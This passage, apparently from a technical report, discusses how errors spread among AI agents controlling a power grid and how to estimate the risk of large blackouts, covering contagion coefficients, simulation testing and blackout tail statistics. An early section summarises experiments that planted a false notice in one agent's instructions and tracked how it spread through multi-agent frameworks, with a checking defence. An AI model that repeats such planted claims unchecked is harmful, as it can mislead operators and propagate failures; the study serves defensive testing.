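| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 3 points |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 7 points |
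| Everyone linked | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 points |

The last column is the square root of the published mean squared error, in percentage points. A variant of the equation that adds exposures instead of multiplying probabilities did much worse in the layered arrangement, with a typical error of 13 points.

These fits are close, but they provide little evidence about the threshold because none of the four arrangements appears to be near the point where growth should turn into decline. The agents almost never dropped the claim, so δ was nearly zero, and any loop satisfies the condition when δ is that low. β is also supposed to describe the agents rather than their connections, yet it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across the arrangements, so a value from one may be wrong for another. Xie and colleagues call the ratio a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

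In their other experiments, which need no equation, they inserted an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached all the agents, while one that began with an ordinary agent reached 15.9 percent in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other. A coordinator that sends targets to a fleet of batteries holds that central position, so it should have its own row in the interaction matrix.

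The proposed defence checks each message between agents before delivery. It splits the message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record pass, and those that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence. The rest get a warning label or a fact-check, depending on the setting. In the equation, blocking lowers β and correction raises δ.

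In the fastest setting, an average of 89 percent of runs ended without the false claim in the final result, compared with 32 percent when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting reached 94 percent but processed nearly three times as much text as the fastest. The "at least 89%" in the paper's abstract is an average over frameworks and types of attack, and the weakest combination reached only 58.3 percent. Detection without blocking made almost no difference, with 3.1 percent of runs ending without the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence.

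With the defence, successful runs took between two and a half and just over three and a half minutes on average. A planning office could tolerate run times that long, but in Spain 19 seconds passed between the first large trip and the next.

### More links, more exposure

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a coefficient that comes closer to λ. In their model an agent can receive a false claim, repeat it as true, or reject it, and R_err is the average number of further agents that each repeating agent converts early on. If all agents are alike,

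R_err = q × τ × ρ(A)

where q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and τ is the amount of exposure one agent delivers over one link before it corrects itself. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) is simply k.

Links also help, because agents can compare answers. Niu and colleagues work through a case with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time by majority vote, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours, but R_err must also stay below 1. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R_err is 0.64 at 16 neighbours and reaches 1 at 25, so 16 to 24 neighbours meets both requirements. With q = 2/3, R_err is 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so no network meets both. The calculation assumes independent errors, so real language models would need more neighbours or might never reach 90 percent.

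In a simulation of 21,000 errors spreading among 32 agents, an outbreak meant that at least seven agents adopted the erroneous claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs at R_err = 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at R_err = 1.20. Outbreaks were more common when R_err was above 1, but they also occurred below 1, and most errors above 1 didn't cause one.

Their experiment with a real model is less informative than it looks. Six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI, answered 36 invented two-option questions. One copy gave a false answer. The others saw it alongside a correct private source, with stated reliabilities of 0.80 for the false answer and between 0.74 and 0.90 for the private source. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the false answer when each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when each had four and 1.667 when each had five.

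All three numbers are one third of the number of neighbours because two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80 and the model followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues say that this tests whether the model follows instructions, not how readily it picks up errors by itself.

In the case with five neighbours, the first-generation average was well above 1, but the cascade stopped after one generation because every agent had already seen the false answer and each answered only once. A first-generation λ above 1 therefore predicts continued growth only while many agents are left to convert.

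### What a value of 1 means in each study

Liu's coefficient is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries give the shift that one agent causes in another. It can't fall below 1 because Liu put a 1 on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. The experiment used three copies of one DeepSeek model that judged each other's answers, and it tracked their preferences for styles of reasoning, such as working step by step, rather than errors. The shifts between agents ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The coefficient was 1.39, which Liu interprets as a cascade when all the agents judge one another.

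Without the diagonal, the figure would be 0.39. Liu acknowledges that any loop of influence pushes it above 1 and leaves a version without the diagonal to future work. The coin-flip average of 0.134 would give about 1 + 2 × 0.134 = 1.27, so random judgements would also count as a cascade. The figure was 1.50 when all three copies had neutral instructions, compared with 1.30 when their instructions were mixed. The copies may simply have drifted towards habits they already shared, and an insertion test can count such a common cause as spread unless it subtracts the background.

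Yu and colleagues compared normal and altered runs of six workflows on three Qwen models, mostly with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Another language model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. From these scores, they estimated how errors combine in an agent's input and how the agent passes them on, then chained the estimates to predict the change in the final answer. Their method has no threshold. They treat each repeated exchange as a new step, so their matrix never contains a loop and its largest eigenvalue is always zero. Their "susceptibility" is the change in the final answer relative to the size of the inserted change.

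| Study | Coefficient | What it measures | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | βρ(A)/δ | Early growth in the chance that agents hold a false claim | Growth above it, decline below; not usable if δ is near zero |
| Niu and colleagues | R_err | Further agents converted by each agent that repeats the claim | As for λ, while many agents remain unconverted |
| Liu | Largest eigenvalue of the contagion matrix | Shifts in preferences, plus 1 for self-influence | The lowest possible value |
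| Yu and colleagues | Susceptibility | Change in the final answer relative to the inserted change | Roughly as much change at the end as at the start; no tipping point |

Only the figure from Niu and colleagues can be compared with the λ of 0.28 from Bonneville's outage records, and even that depends on how many agents the test included.

Yu and colleagues' method may nevertheless be the most useful for comparing how fragile two workflows are, although it can't show whether either is safe. It requires measurements of single agents rather than of every possible failure. The predicted order of susceptibility agreed well with the measured order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.47 for the best simpler method. The method was much worse at predicting the size of that susceptibility. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly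 better than the simpler method's 0.25 or 0.26.

The scores are also uncertain. The better candidate scoring models' agreement with stronger models reached 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for made-up content, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yu and colleagues add that this check does not validate their archived prediction results, which used an earlier scoring method.

In the study's clearest result, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent received the same false information. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In these workflows, a common-cause error did far more damage than an error that had to spread from one agent to the others.

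### From answering questions to controlling voltage

None of these four studies had agents run a grid, so none gives a failure rate for a grid task. Their coefficients may be too high or too low for grid control.

A test that checks only whether agents believe each other's false claims would miss failures that spread through the grid itself. If a battery charges when it shouldn't, it lowers the voltage, and the other agents respond to an accurate reading. Each may follow its own rules correctly and still make things worse, as the data centres in Virginia could have done on a weaker grid.

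Recovery probably works differently as well. In the text experiments, agents almost never dropped a claim, since nothing in the conversation contradicted it. A control agent gets a new measurement every few seconds, which could quickly correct a mistaken belief. But a plant that has tripped may stay off for hours, even if the agents have corrected their mistake.

The size and direction of an error matter on a grid, while quiz answers are mostly just right or wrong. The agents in these tests were also poor at their tasks even without inserted errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' workflows, inserting an error cut accuracy from 38 percent to 8 percent. Nobody knows whether agents that err once in a million decisions would pass on errors more or less readily than these did.

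The results apply best to language-model agents that work by exchanging text, such as assistants that prepare switching plans or summarise outage reports. For other agents, the studies are more useful for designing tests than for supplying values of λ.

### Agents that follow known equations

When control agents respond to their surroundings by a simple formula, an assessor can calculate how trouble spreads among them without running them. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study robots that have to agree on a meeting time in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*. (This Liu is not the author of *Contagion Networks*.) Each robot keeps moving its proposed time towards its neighbours' proposals, but it sees those proposals with a delay, and random noise disturbs its own. Batteries that adjust their output towards their neighbours' would follow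 much the same equation.

In the long run, the agents' deviations from the group average follow a joint normal distribution. Its variances and correlations depend only on the network, the delay and the noise. An assessor who knows them can use a standard formula to calculate the chance that one agent leaves its safe range if another already has. Suppose two agents' deviations have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the safe range is ±3. Overall, each agent is outside that range 0.27 percent of the time. If one agent is at 3.5, the other's expected deviation becomes 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 and its standard deviation falls to 0.8. The chance that the second agent is outside the range rises to 13 percent, almost 50 times as high.

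Liu and colleagues calculate risk given any number of failed agents and update the result each time another one fails. They report the tail average, here the mean deviation in the worst 10 percent of cases, because it also reflects how far an agent strays. In a line of 20 agents, the risk stayed close to the failed agent. When one central agent was linked to all the others, it was at the highest risk.

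If there is a delay, adding links can increase the risk because agents react strongly to old information. When every agent links to every other with a strength of 1, the group is stable only if the number of agents times the delay is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.05, the group can have at most 31 agents. Adding a 32nd agent would make the group's swings keep growing, even if none of the other agents changed.

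These calculations assume that the assessor knows the delay and the noise exactly. Pandey and Motee (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, instead give each quantity a range and calculate the worst case within it. For 20 fully linked agents with an assumed delay of 0.05, their formula implies that a delay 20 percent longer raises the variance of each agent's deviation by 56 percent, while a delay 20 percent shorter lowers it by 28 percent. An assessor who uses the average delay will therefore underestimate the risk. Pandey and Motee vary the noise, the delay and the strength of the links one at a time, so their worst case does not cover simultaneous errors in all three.

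In both papers, an agent that drifts outside its safe range keeps following the same equation, and no equipment disconnects. The assumed normal distribution also rules out heavy tails. The method suits the minutes before a cascade, when an assessor wants to know whether small deviations will stay small. It doesn't apply to learned policies or language models unless their behaviour is close to linear.

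### Testing in a simulated grid

For other agents, the insertion test needs a simulated grid, so that errors can travel through voltage and frequency as well as through messages. The assessor connects the actual agent software, rather than a simplified copy, to the simulator and gives the simulated relays the settings measured on the real ones. At many Spanish plants, the measured settings differed from the required ones.

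The simulation has to represent timing accurately. Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE for training and testing learned policies, normally advances in five-minute steps, so the 27 seconds from the Granada trip to the final collapse would fall within one step. The simulated clock also has to keep running while an agent decides. Many simulators pause it, so a language model that takes eight seconds to answer seems to act instantly, and the test hides the stale readings that caused trouble at Amazon.

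Suppose an assessor inserts 400 errors in ordinary conditions and 400 on simulated evenings when the grid is close to its limits. The first set leads to 8 further errors and the second to 240, so λ is 0.02 ± 0.01 in ordinary conditions and 0.60 ± 0.08 on stressed evenings. If one error in a hundred happens on a stressed evening, the overall average is only 0.026, so the assessor should report both values.

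A small test fleet can also give a λ that is far too low, because every nearby battery reads the full change in voltage, however many batteries there are. Niu and colleagues prove that adding links doesn't affect R_err if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, but voltage isn't divided this way. If an error in a fleet of ten causes an average of 0.05 further errors among the other nine, the same error among 500 similar batteries on the same part of the grid could cause 0.05 × 499/9, or about 2.8. Real fleets spread over a wider area, which lowers the number. The assessor should test several fleet sizes to see how λ changes before extrapolating.

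### Running agents beside live operations

In shadow operation, the agents receive live data and make decisions that are not carried out. Engineers compare each decision with what the operators did and with the correct decision. The live data exposes the agents to faulty sensors, unusual market days and other conditions that the builders of a simulator didn't think of. Engineers can also see which agents make mistakes at the same time, which gives them a first estimate of the common-cause share.

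Running an agent without authority can't measure λ directly, because the agent never changes what the others read. The assessor can instead combine this test with the simulator. Suppose the simulator shows that one wrongly charging battery lowers the voltage by 1 percent at 40 others. The assessor then gives copies of the agents the live data with the voltage lowered by 1 percent, and they make a wrong decision in an extra 0.5 percent of cases. The estimate of λ is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2. Yu and colleagues also separate what reaches an agent from how it responds. The estimate omits any path that the simulator omits, so any such path in the coupling table needs its own calculation.

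Shadow operation is also slow. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If they are all correct, the 3/n rule shows only that its error rate is probably below one in 35,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take more than 28 years, or a year with 29 agents whose errors were independent. In a mild year, the grid may never come close to its limits, so the report on a shadow trial should list the worst conditions that occurred during the trial.

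## Calculating the chance of very large failures

Once an assessor has a value for λ, the branching process gives the probability of a cascade of any size. If each failure causes a Poisson-distributed number of further failures, the total N that results from one starting failure, including that failure, follows the Borel distribution:

P(N = n) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^(n−1) / n!

At λ = 0.28, 76 percent of cascades stop at the first failure, 16 percent have two failures and 5 percent have three. The table shows how the chance of a large cascade depends on λ.

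| λ | Mean total | 10 or more failures | 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.04% | Practically never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.75 | 4 | 9.5% | 0.025% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1 | Infinite | 26% | 8% |

When λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean number of failures in a cascade rises fivefold, but the chance of 100 or more failures rises about a billionfold. Comparing two systems by their average cascade size therefore hides most of the difference in risk.

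The reason is easier to see in an approximation that holds for large n:

P(N = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/c) / (λ√(2π)), where c = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

The first factor is a power law, which falls slowly as n grows, and the second is an exponential, which makes the probability fall much faster once n is well above the cut-off c. At λ = 0.28, c is about 2 failures, so the exponential makes the probability fall quickly almost from the start. At λ = 0.9, c is 187. At λ = 1, c is infinite and only the power law remains, so the chance of n or more failures is about 0.8/√n, which falls only about threefold each time n grows tenfold.

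Errors in λ change the tail even more than they change the mean. In the earlier example, an assessor needed 1,383 inserted errors to measure a λ of 0.9 to within 0.05. The chance of 100 or more failures could still be from 0.6 percent (if λ is 0.85) to 4.1 percent (if λ is 0.95).

### Testing the formula on line outages

For Bonneville's line outages, where λ averages 0.28, the formula gives a 0.04 percent chance that a cascade will have ten or more outages. Dobson and colleagues found that 0.7 percent of cascades were that large. Among 6,687 cascades, that is about 47, compared with the two or three the formula predicts.

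Part of the gap comes from cascades that start with several outages at once. In Bonneville's data, 8.4 percent began with two, 1.5 percent with more than three and 0.2 percent with more than five. For m starting failures, the formula becomes

P(N = n) = (m/n) × e^(−λn) × (λn)^(n−m) / (n−m)!

At λ = 0.28, the chance of reaching ten outages is 0.2 percent with two starting outages, 1 percent with three and 10 percent with five. The average over the recorded starts is roughly 0.2 percent. The exact average depends on how the larger groups of starting outages break down by size, which Dobson and colleagues don't report.

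Weather accounts for more. About 21 percent of the cascades included a weather-related outage, and these had a λ of 0.55, compared with 0.13 for the rest. With a single starting outage, the weather-related cascades have a 2.3 percent chance of reaching ten and the others have almost none, so the overall chance is about 0.5 percent. Combining weather with multiple starting outages raises it to about 0.8 percent, slightly more than the observed share.

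So the gap seems to close, but this isn't an independent test, because the two values of λ come from the same cascades that the model is supposed to predict. The method used to classify cascades by weather also probably exaggerates the difference between the two values.

The combined model also underestimates longer cascades. In Dobson's fitted distribution, 0.5 percent of cascades last ten generations or more. A constant λ of 0.28 gives about 0.001 percent, and even the mixture of weather and multiple starts gives only 0.07 percent. The longest cascade in the related ten-year record had 110 generations, but under the mixture only about one cascade in a billion would have 100 or more outages. In the longest cascades, λ must have been much higher than 0.55, whether because the grid weakens as a cascade goes on or because a few days are far worse than the rest. To estimate the chance of a very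 large failure, an assessor should therefore use the λ of stressed conditions, weighted by how often they occur, and not the yearly average.

A common-cause error among control agents can start a cascade with a very large number of failures. If a bad update makes 300 agents fail at once, the cascade begins with 300 failures, even if λ is near zero.

### What blackout records show

Most line outages cut off no customers, so the number of failures does not measure the size of a blackout. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed blackout sizes directly, using 22 years of reports to NERC from 1984 to 2006. Companies had to report events such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes. The paper corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts, because companies file their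 reports quickly and the first numbers were too low.

For the Western Interconnection, the connected grid of western North America, they convert the results into counts over 200 years at the recorded rate.

| Customer load lost | Blackouts in 200 years |
|---|---|
| More than 100 MW | 810 |
| More than 500 MW | 441 |
| More than 1,000 MW | 243 |
| More than 5,000 MW | 45 |
| More than 10,000 MW | 18 |

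A blackout above 10,000 megawatts therefore happens about every 11 years on average. If the number of blackouts had kept falling exponentially with size, at the rate seen between 500 and 1,000 megawatts, one this large would happen about every 38,000 years.

Researchers usually summarize such data with the exponent α of a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. Several later studies give comparable figures. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) used US government reports from 2002 to 2018. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) estimated customer costs at five utilities in the Northeast and Midwest. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages in large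 events* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) counted the outages in each event at one northeastern utility over six years.

| Data | Measure of size | Tail starts at | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–2006 (Carreras and colleagues) | Load lost | 850 MW | 1.16 ± 0.10 |
| Western Interconnection, same study | Load lost | 260 MW | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Eastern Interconnection, same study | Load lost | 245 MW | 0.82 ± 0.06 (poor fit) |
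| North America, same study | Customers | 90,000 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| United States, 2002–2018 (Nesti and colleagues) | Customers | 140,000 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |
| Five local utilities (Ahmad and Dobson) | Customer cost | Top 5 or 10% of events | 0.73 to 1.47 |
| One local utility (Ahmad and Dobson) | Outages | 10 | 1.3 |

The last two rows describe local networks, where the large events are mostly storms that damage many lines. They support the general finding of heavy tails but provide little evidence about cascades. For other countries, *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists exponents of about 1.6 for New Zealand and Sweden and 1.8 for China. These appear to describe the probability of a given size rather than of exceeding it, so they are comparable with the table only after subtracting 1.

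Large blackouts also account for most of the total cost. Carreras and colleagues assume that cost grows with the 1.5th power of the load lost, because larger blackouts last longer. Under that assumption, Western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts cost about 12 times as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts. If cost is proportional to the load lost, they still cost nearly 3 times as much.

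### A grid near its critical point, or a few big cities

Why blackouts have heavy tails is unsettled, and the answer affects what a new fleet of agents might change.

One explanation is that the grid keeps itself close to the point where λ reaches 1. Growing demand uses up spare capacity until a large blackout prompts upgrades, and then the cycle repeats. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and their standard example is a sandpile that grows until one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. Carreras, Newman and colleagues argued for this explanation in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They found that 15 years of blackouts resembled a simulated sandpile in their heavy tail and moderate long-term correlations.

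In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005), Weron and Simonsen objected that blackouts were seasonal and that the waiting times between them did not follow the exponential pattern they expected from a sandpile model. Carreras and colleagues answered in 2016 that a slowly changing blackout rate explains the waiting times, and that these times reflect what sets blackouts off rather than how the grid responds. That reply seems right, but the newer data weakened their own evidence of long-term memory, which they measure with the Hurst exponent. The exponent is 0.5 if past blackouts have no effect on later ones. It was 0.60 for load lost in the east and 0.46 in the west.

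Nesti and colleagues propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. When line failures split a grid into islands, an island with too little generation has to cut off customers, and the number cut off depends mainly on the population of its largest city. City populations follow a power law, so blackout sizes would follow one with the same exponent. In US data the exponents were 1.37 for cities and 1.31 for blackouts, within each other's margin of error. A branching process at λ = 1 would give 0.5, far from any value in the table.

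Nesti and colleagues' simulations on a model of the German grid partly fit this picture. Nearly 98 percent of blackouts involved a single split at moderate loading, and 90 percent did at high loading, whereas a branching process builds a large blackout from many small steps. But the German model produced no power law. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to its size, because it has fewer than 600 nodes and they think about 10,000 are needed. The match between the US exponents also depends on the threshold. Using customer numbers from an earlier period and a threshold of 90,000, Carreras and colleagues got an exponent of 0.82, which is far from the one for cities.

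In the city model, upgrades to the network make large blackouts only modestly rarer and leave the exponent unchanged. In the critical model, the margin matters much more, though growing demand may use up any increase in it. Hartmann and colleagues review these and other explanations and conclude that nobody has a full explanation yet. Both mechanisms could be at work, with λ determining how many components fail and city sizes determining how many people each failure affects. In that case, new agents could raise the number of large failures without changing the exponent in blackout records.

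### Whether the tail is a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the standard tests for power laws in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) and applied them to 24 data sets. They found the power law truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in English text. The main rival is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Its tail is also heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law. The tests ruled out the log-normal for only one data set.

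It is doubtful whether blackout sizes follow a power law. *Powerlaw* (2013), the guide to a software package for fitting power laws, uses the number of Americans affected by blackouts from 1984 to 2002 as its example of a poor fit. For European transmission failures, *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found moderate support for a power law on two of three measures of size. But the law covered so few events that, according to the study, it is doubtful that the European grid operates near a critical point.

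Large blackouts are far more common than an exponential curve would suggest, whether a power law or a log-normal is right. The choice between those two matters mainly for blackouts larger than any on record. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) compares the two curves, fitted to the same events, for one largely urban area in Massachusetts. Estimating the mean size of large events there to within about 10 percent would take 18,000 large events with the power law and 800 with the log-normal.

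### Fitting the tail

An assessor with a list of losses can avoid choosing between these curves at the start. By a theorem of extreme value theory, for a wide range of distributions the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. With u as the threshold and y as the excess above it,

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A power law with exponent α has ξ = 1/α. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential, and a negative ξ means losses have a maximum. *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* (2019) applies the method to electricity demand minus wind power, to estimate the chance of shortages worse than any in the data.

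Suppose a region has records of 2,000 loss events over 20 years, or 100 a year.

The assessor first chooses a threshold. A common starting point, according to *ExGAN* (2020), is the 95th percentile, which here is 500 megawatts and leaves 100 events above it. A lower threshold gives more data but includes ordinary events that don't belong to the tail. To check the choice, the assessor estimates the shape at many thresholds and looks for a range where it stays nearly constant, as Nesti and colleagues did. There may be no perfect choice. In their study of outages per event, Ahmad and Dobson got the best fit with a threshold of 20 outages but chose 10, because 20 left too few events for a stable index.

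The fit should use maximum likelihood, which finds the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. A popular shortcut, drawing a straight line through a graph with logarithmic axes, is potentially "grossly erroneous" according to *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. Suppose maximum likelihood gives σ = 300 megawatts and ξ = 0.5.

The assessor then checks the fit by measuring the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, generating many artificial data sets from the curve, refitting each one, and counting how often its gap is larger than the real one. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), which uses this procedure for losses from cyberattacks, treats a power law as plausible if more than 10 percent of the artificial data sets have a larger gap. It then compares the power law with a log-normal and with a power law that has a cut-off.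 Passing the first check proves little when data are scarce, because a power law is then hard to rule out (*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, 2012). A high R² on a logarithmic graph is even weaker evidence, because many other curves look nearly straight on such a graph. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) nevertheless takes an R² of 0.949 as a sign that US air traffic is in a critical state.

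### Value at risk and tail average

Two numbers usually summarise the tail. *Value at risk* is the loss that events exceed only with a stated small probability p. The *tail average* is the mean loss in those worst cases. If a share p_u of all events exceeds the threshold, then

value at risk = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/p_u)^(−ξ) − 1]

tail average = (value at risk + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

The second formula holds only if ξ is below 1. In the example, p_u is 5 percent. For the worst 0.1 percent of events, which happen about once in ten years, the value at risk is 4,100 megawatts and the tail average is 8,400 megawatts.

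These figures are less precise than they look. With k events above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.15 here, so the 95 percent range for ξ is 0.2 to 0.8. Over that range, with σ held at 300, the value at risk runs from 2,300 to 8,700 megawatts and the tail average from 3,100 to 43,000. A full calculation would also vary σ, by bootstrapping whole storms or days and refitting the model to each sample.

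For a pure power law, the tail average is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk.

| α | Tail average ÷ value at risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or less | Infinite |

Most of the measured exponents fall in the lower half of this table. At Nesti and colleagues' estimate of 1.31, the tail average is 4.2 times the value at risk. Varying the exponent by two standard deviations in either direction gives ratios from 3.1 to 7.7. At Carreras and colleagues' western estimate of 0.98, the fitted curve has no finite mean.

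Researchers who work with blackout data therefore distrust the tail average. Carreras and colleagues estimate that western blackouts above 100 megawatts average about 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 4,500. The average from a single year would fall within 500 megawatts of the true mean only 15 percent of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. They advise against using mean blackout size or the tail average. In their cost study, Ahmad and Dobson conclude that value at risk remains valid but the tail average cannot be applied.

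Ahmad and Dobson prefer to average the logarithms of the large losses, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity follows a well-behaved exponential distribution. For customer minutes without power, about 200 large events are enough to estimate their logarithmic index to within 10 percent. Without logarithms, the index needs between 800 and 420,000 events, depending on the utility and the curve. The highest figure is for a small utility in Iowa, which has 74 large events a year and would need more than 5,000 years to record that many.

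The logarithmic index is good for tracking whether a grid is getting better or worse, but it is less useful for deciding how bad a failure society could bear, because making the largest of 200 events ten times worse barely changes the index. Value at risk is similarly limited because it doesn't measure how far losses exceed it. An assessor can report value at risk at several probabilities, the exponent with its range, and a tail average calculated up to a stated physical limit.

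### The largest possible loss

A blackout can't be larger than the connected grid, so a real tail average is always finite. If the region in the example has a peak demand of 20,000 megawatts and the assessor counts any larger loss as 20,000, the tail average falls from 8,400 to 7,500 megawatts. The top of the range falls from 43,000 to 15,200 megawatts, but the range is still wide.

The limit is uncertain. Carreras and colleagues put it at about 150,000 megawatts for the Western Interconnection, five times the largest blackout in their data. Ahmad and Dobson set the limit on customer costs at the cost of a total blackout lasting a month. At the utility where they counted outages, they put the maximum at roughly 5,000 outages in one event, compared with 1,540 in the largest event recorded. Nobody knows whether blackouts near such limits are as likely as the fitted curve implies. They might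 be rarer, because a λ below 1 eventually cuts off the tail. They might also be more common if the most extreme events are outliers with their own causes, which smaller events would not reveal, a possibility raised in *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*.

The number of agents also limits how far a cascade can spread among them. If λ starts at 1.2, about 31 percent of cascades in the branching model never stop. In a fleet of 500 agents that all affect one another equally, such a cascade would typically end after about a third of them had failed. But a few hundred batteries can trip lines and power plants that the agents don't control, so the blackout can exceed the fleet's own capacity.

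### Simulating rare cascades

Fitting the tail of a loss distribution requires a record of large losses, which a new fleet of agents does not have. A simulator can produce large failures without waiting for real ones, but running it enough times to estimate a small probability is slow. Estimating a probability p to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100/p runs. For a one-in-a-million blackout, that is 100 million runs, or 190 years of computing at one minute per run.

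Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in simulation and then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose the simulator gives an agent an error rate of one in 100 at a critical decision, where the true rate is one in a million. Each run in which the agent errs at that decision then counts as one ten-thousandth of a run. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) applies this method at each step of a cascade. The altered probabilities are hard to choose well. If they rarely produce the combinations of failures that lead to large blackouts, the estimate can be far too low and still look stable.

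Importance splitting estimates the chance of a rare failure without changing the probabilities in the simulation. The simulator saves every run that reaches a first level of trouble, copies it, and continues the copies with fresh random numbers until some reach the next level. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares of runs that reach each level from the one before. If that share is one in ten at each of six levels, the probability is one in a million, and 5,000 runs per level give an error of about 10 percent in the ideal case. This takes 30,000 partial runs, while plain simulation needs 100 million runs for the same error. Copies of a run share its early history, so the true error is somewhat larger. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) uses the method to estimate the chance that power plants fail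 to meet demand.

Splitting needs a score for how close each simulated run is to disaster, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good one as a well-known and difficult problem. For control agents, the score should include how close voltages and line flows are to the thresholds in the coupling table, because lost megawatts, an obvious score for a cascade, are sometimes a bad one. In Spain, the voltage had been rising for minutes before the first large trip, so a score based on losses alone would have discarded runs that were about to collapse.

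When the causes are simple, a formula can identify the conditions most likely to start a failure. In the supplement to *Emergent failures and cascades in power grids*, Nesti, Zocca and Zwart (2018) model wind and solar output as normally distributed fluctuations around a forecast. They derive the most likely combination of fluctuations that would overload each line, then check which other lines would fail once power shifts away from the overloaded one. An assessor could start the simulated cascades from those combinations.

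Fitting is the better choice if the records contain at least a hundred or so large events and the grid has changed little since they happened. Simulation is better if the agents are new, or if the loss being estimated is far larger than any on record. It also lets the assessor trace how each simulated blackout developed, although *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) cautions that such techniques offer little physical insight into why severe blackouts happen. The simulator may also lack some of the paths by which failures spread. The assessor can test for this by simulating the grid as it was before the agents arrived and comparing the frequency of medium-sized losses, such as those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, with the records. If the frequencies don't match, the simulator's estimate for losses of 10,000 megawatts should not be trusted.

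### Too few events and old data

Very small samples can produce a confident-looking exponent. For a power law, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = k / Σ ln(x/u)

where the sum runs over the k losses x above the threshold u. Suppose four blackouts exceeded 100 megawatts, with losses of 120, 150, 250 and 700. The estimate is 4/3.45 = 1.16, so the tail average is about seven times the value at risk. Without the largest blackout, α is 2.0 and the ratio is 2. A single event has changed the answer more than threefold, and next year's worst event could do the same again. In the data of Carreras and colleagues, adding one imaginary blackout of the entire Western Interconnection raised the estimated risk from large blackouts almost fivefold under their main cost assumption.

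Removing the largest event as an outlier makes the estimate more stable but also makes it wrong. Carreras and colleagues note that many organisations exclude large events from their statistics, sometimes only because the events don't fit a model without a heavy tail. The assessor should ask the data provider which events it left out before fitting a model.

Old data, however plentiful, also can't show how new agents will behave. Carreras and colleagues' blackout data end in 2006. Suppose a new fleet of agents raises λ on stressed evenings from 0.55 to 0.75. The mean cascade on those evenings would grow only from 2.2 failures to 4, but the chance of 100 or more failures would rise more than 100,000-fold, from 2 in a billion to 1 in 4,000. A tail fitted to the old data would miss this increase, and its confidence range would be no wider, because the range reflects only the number of past events.

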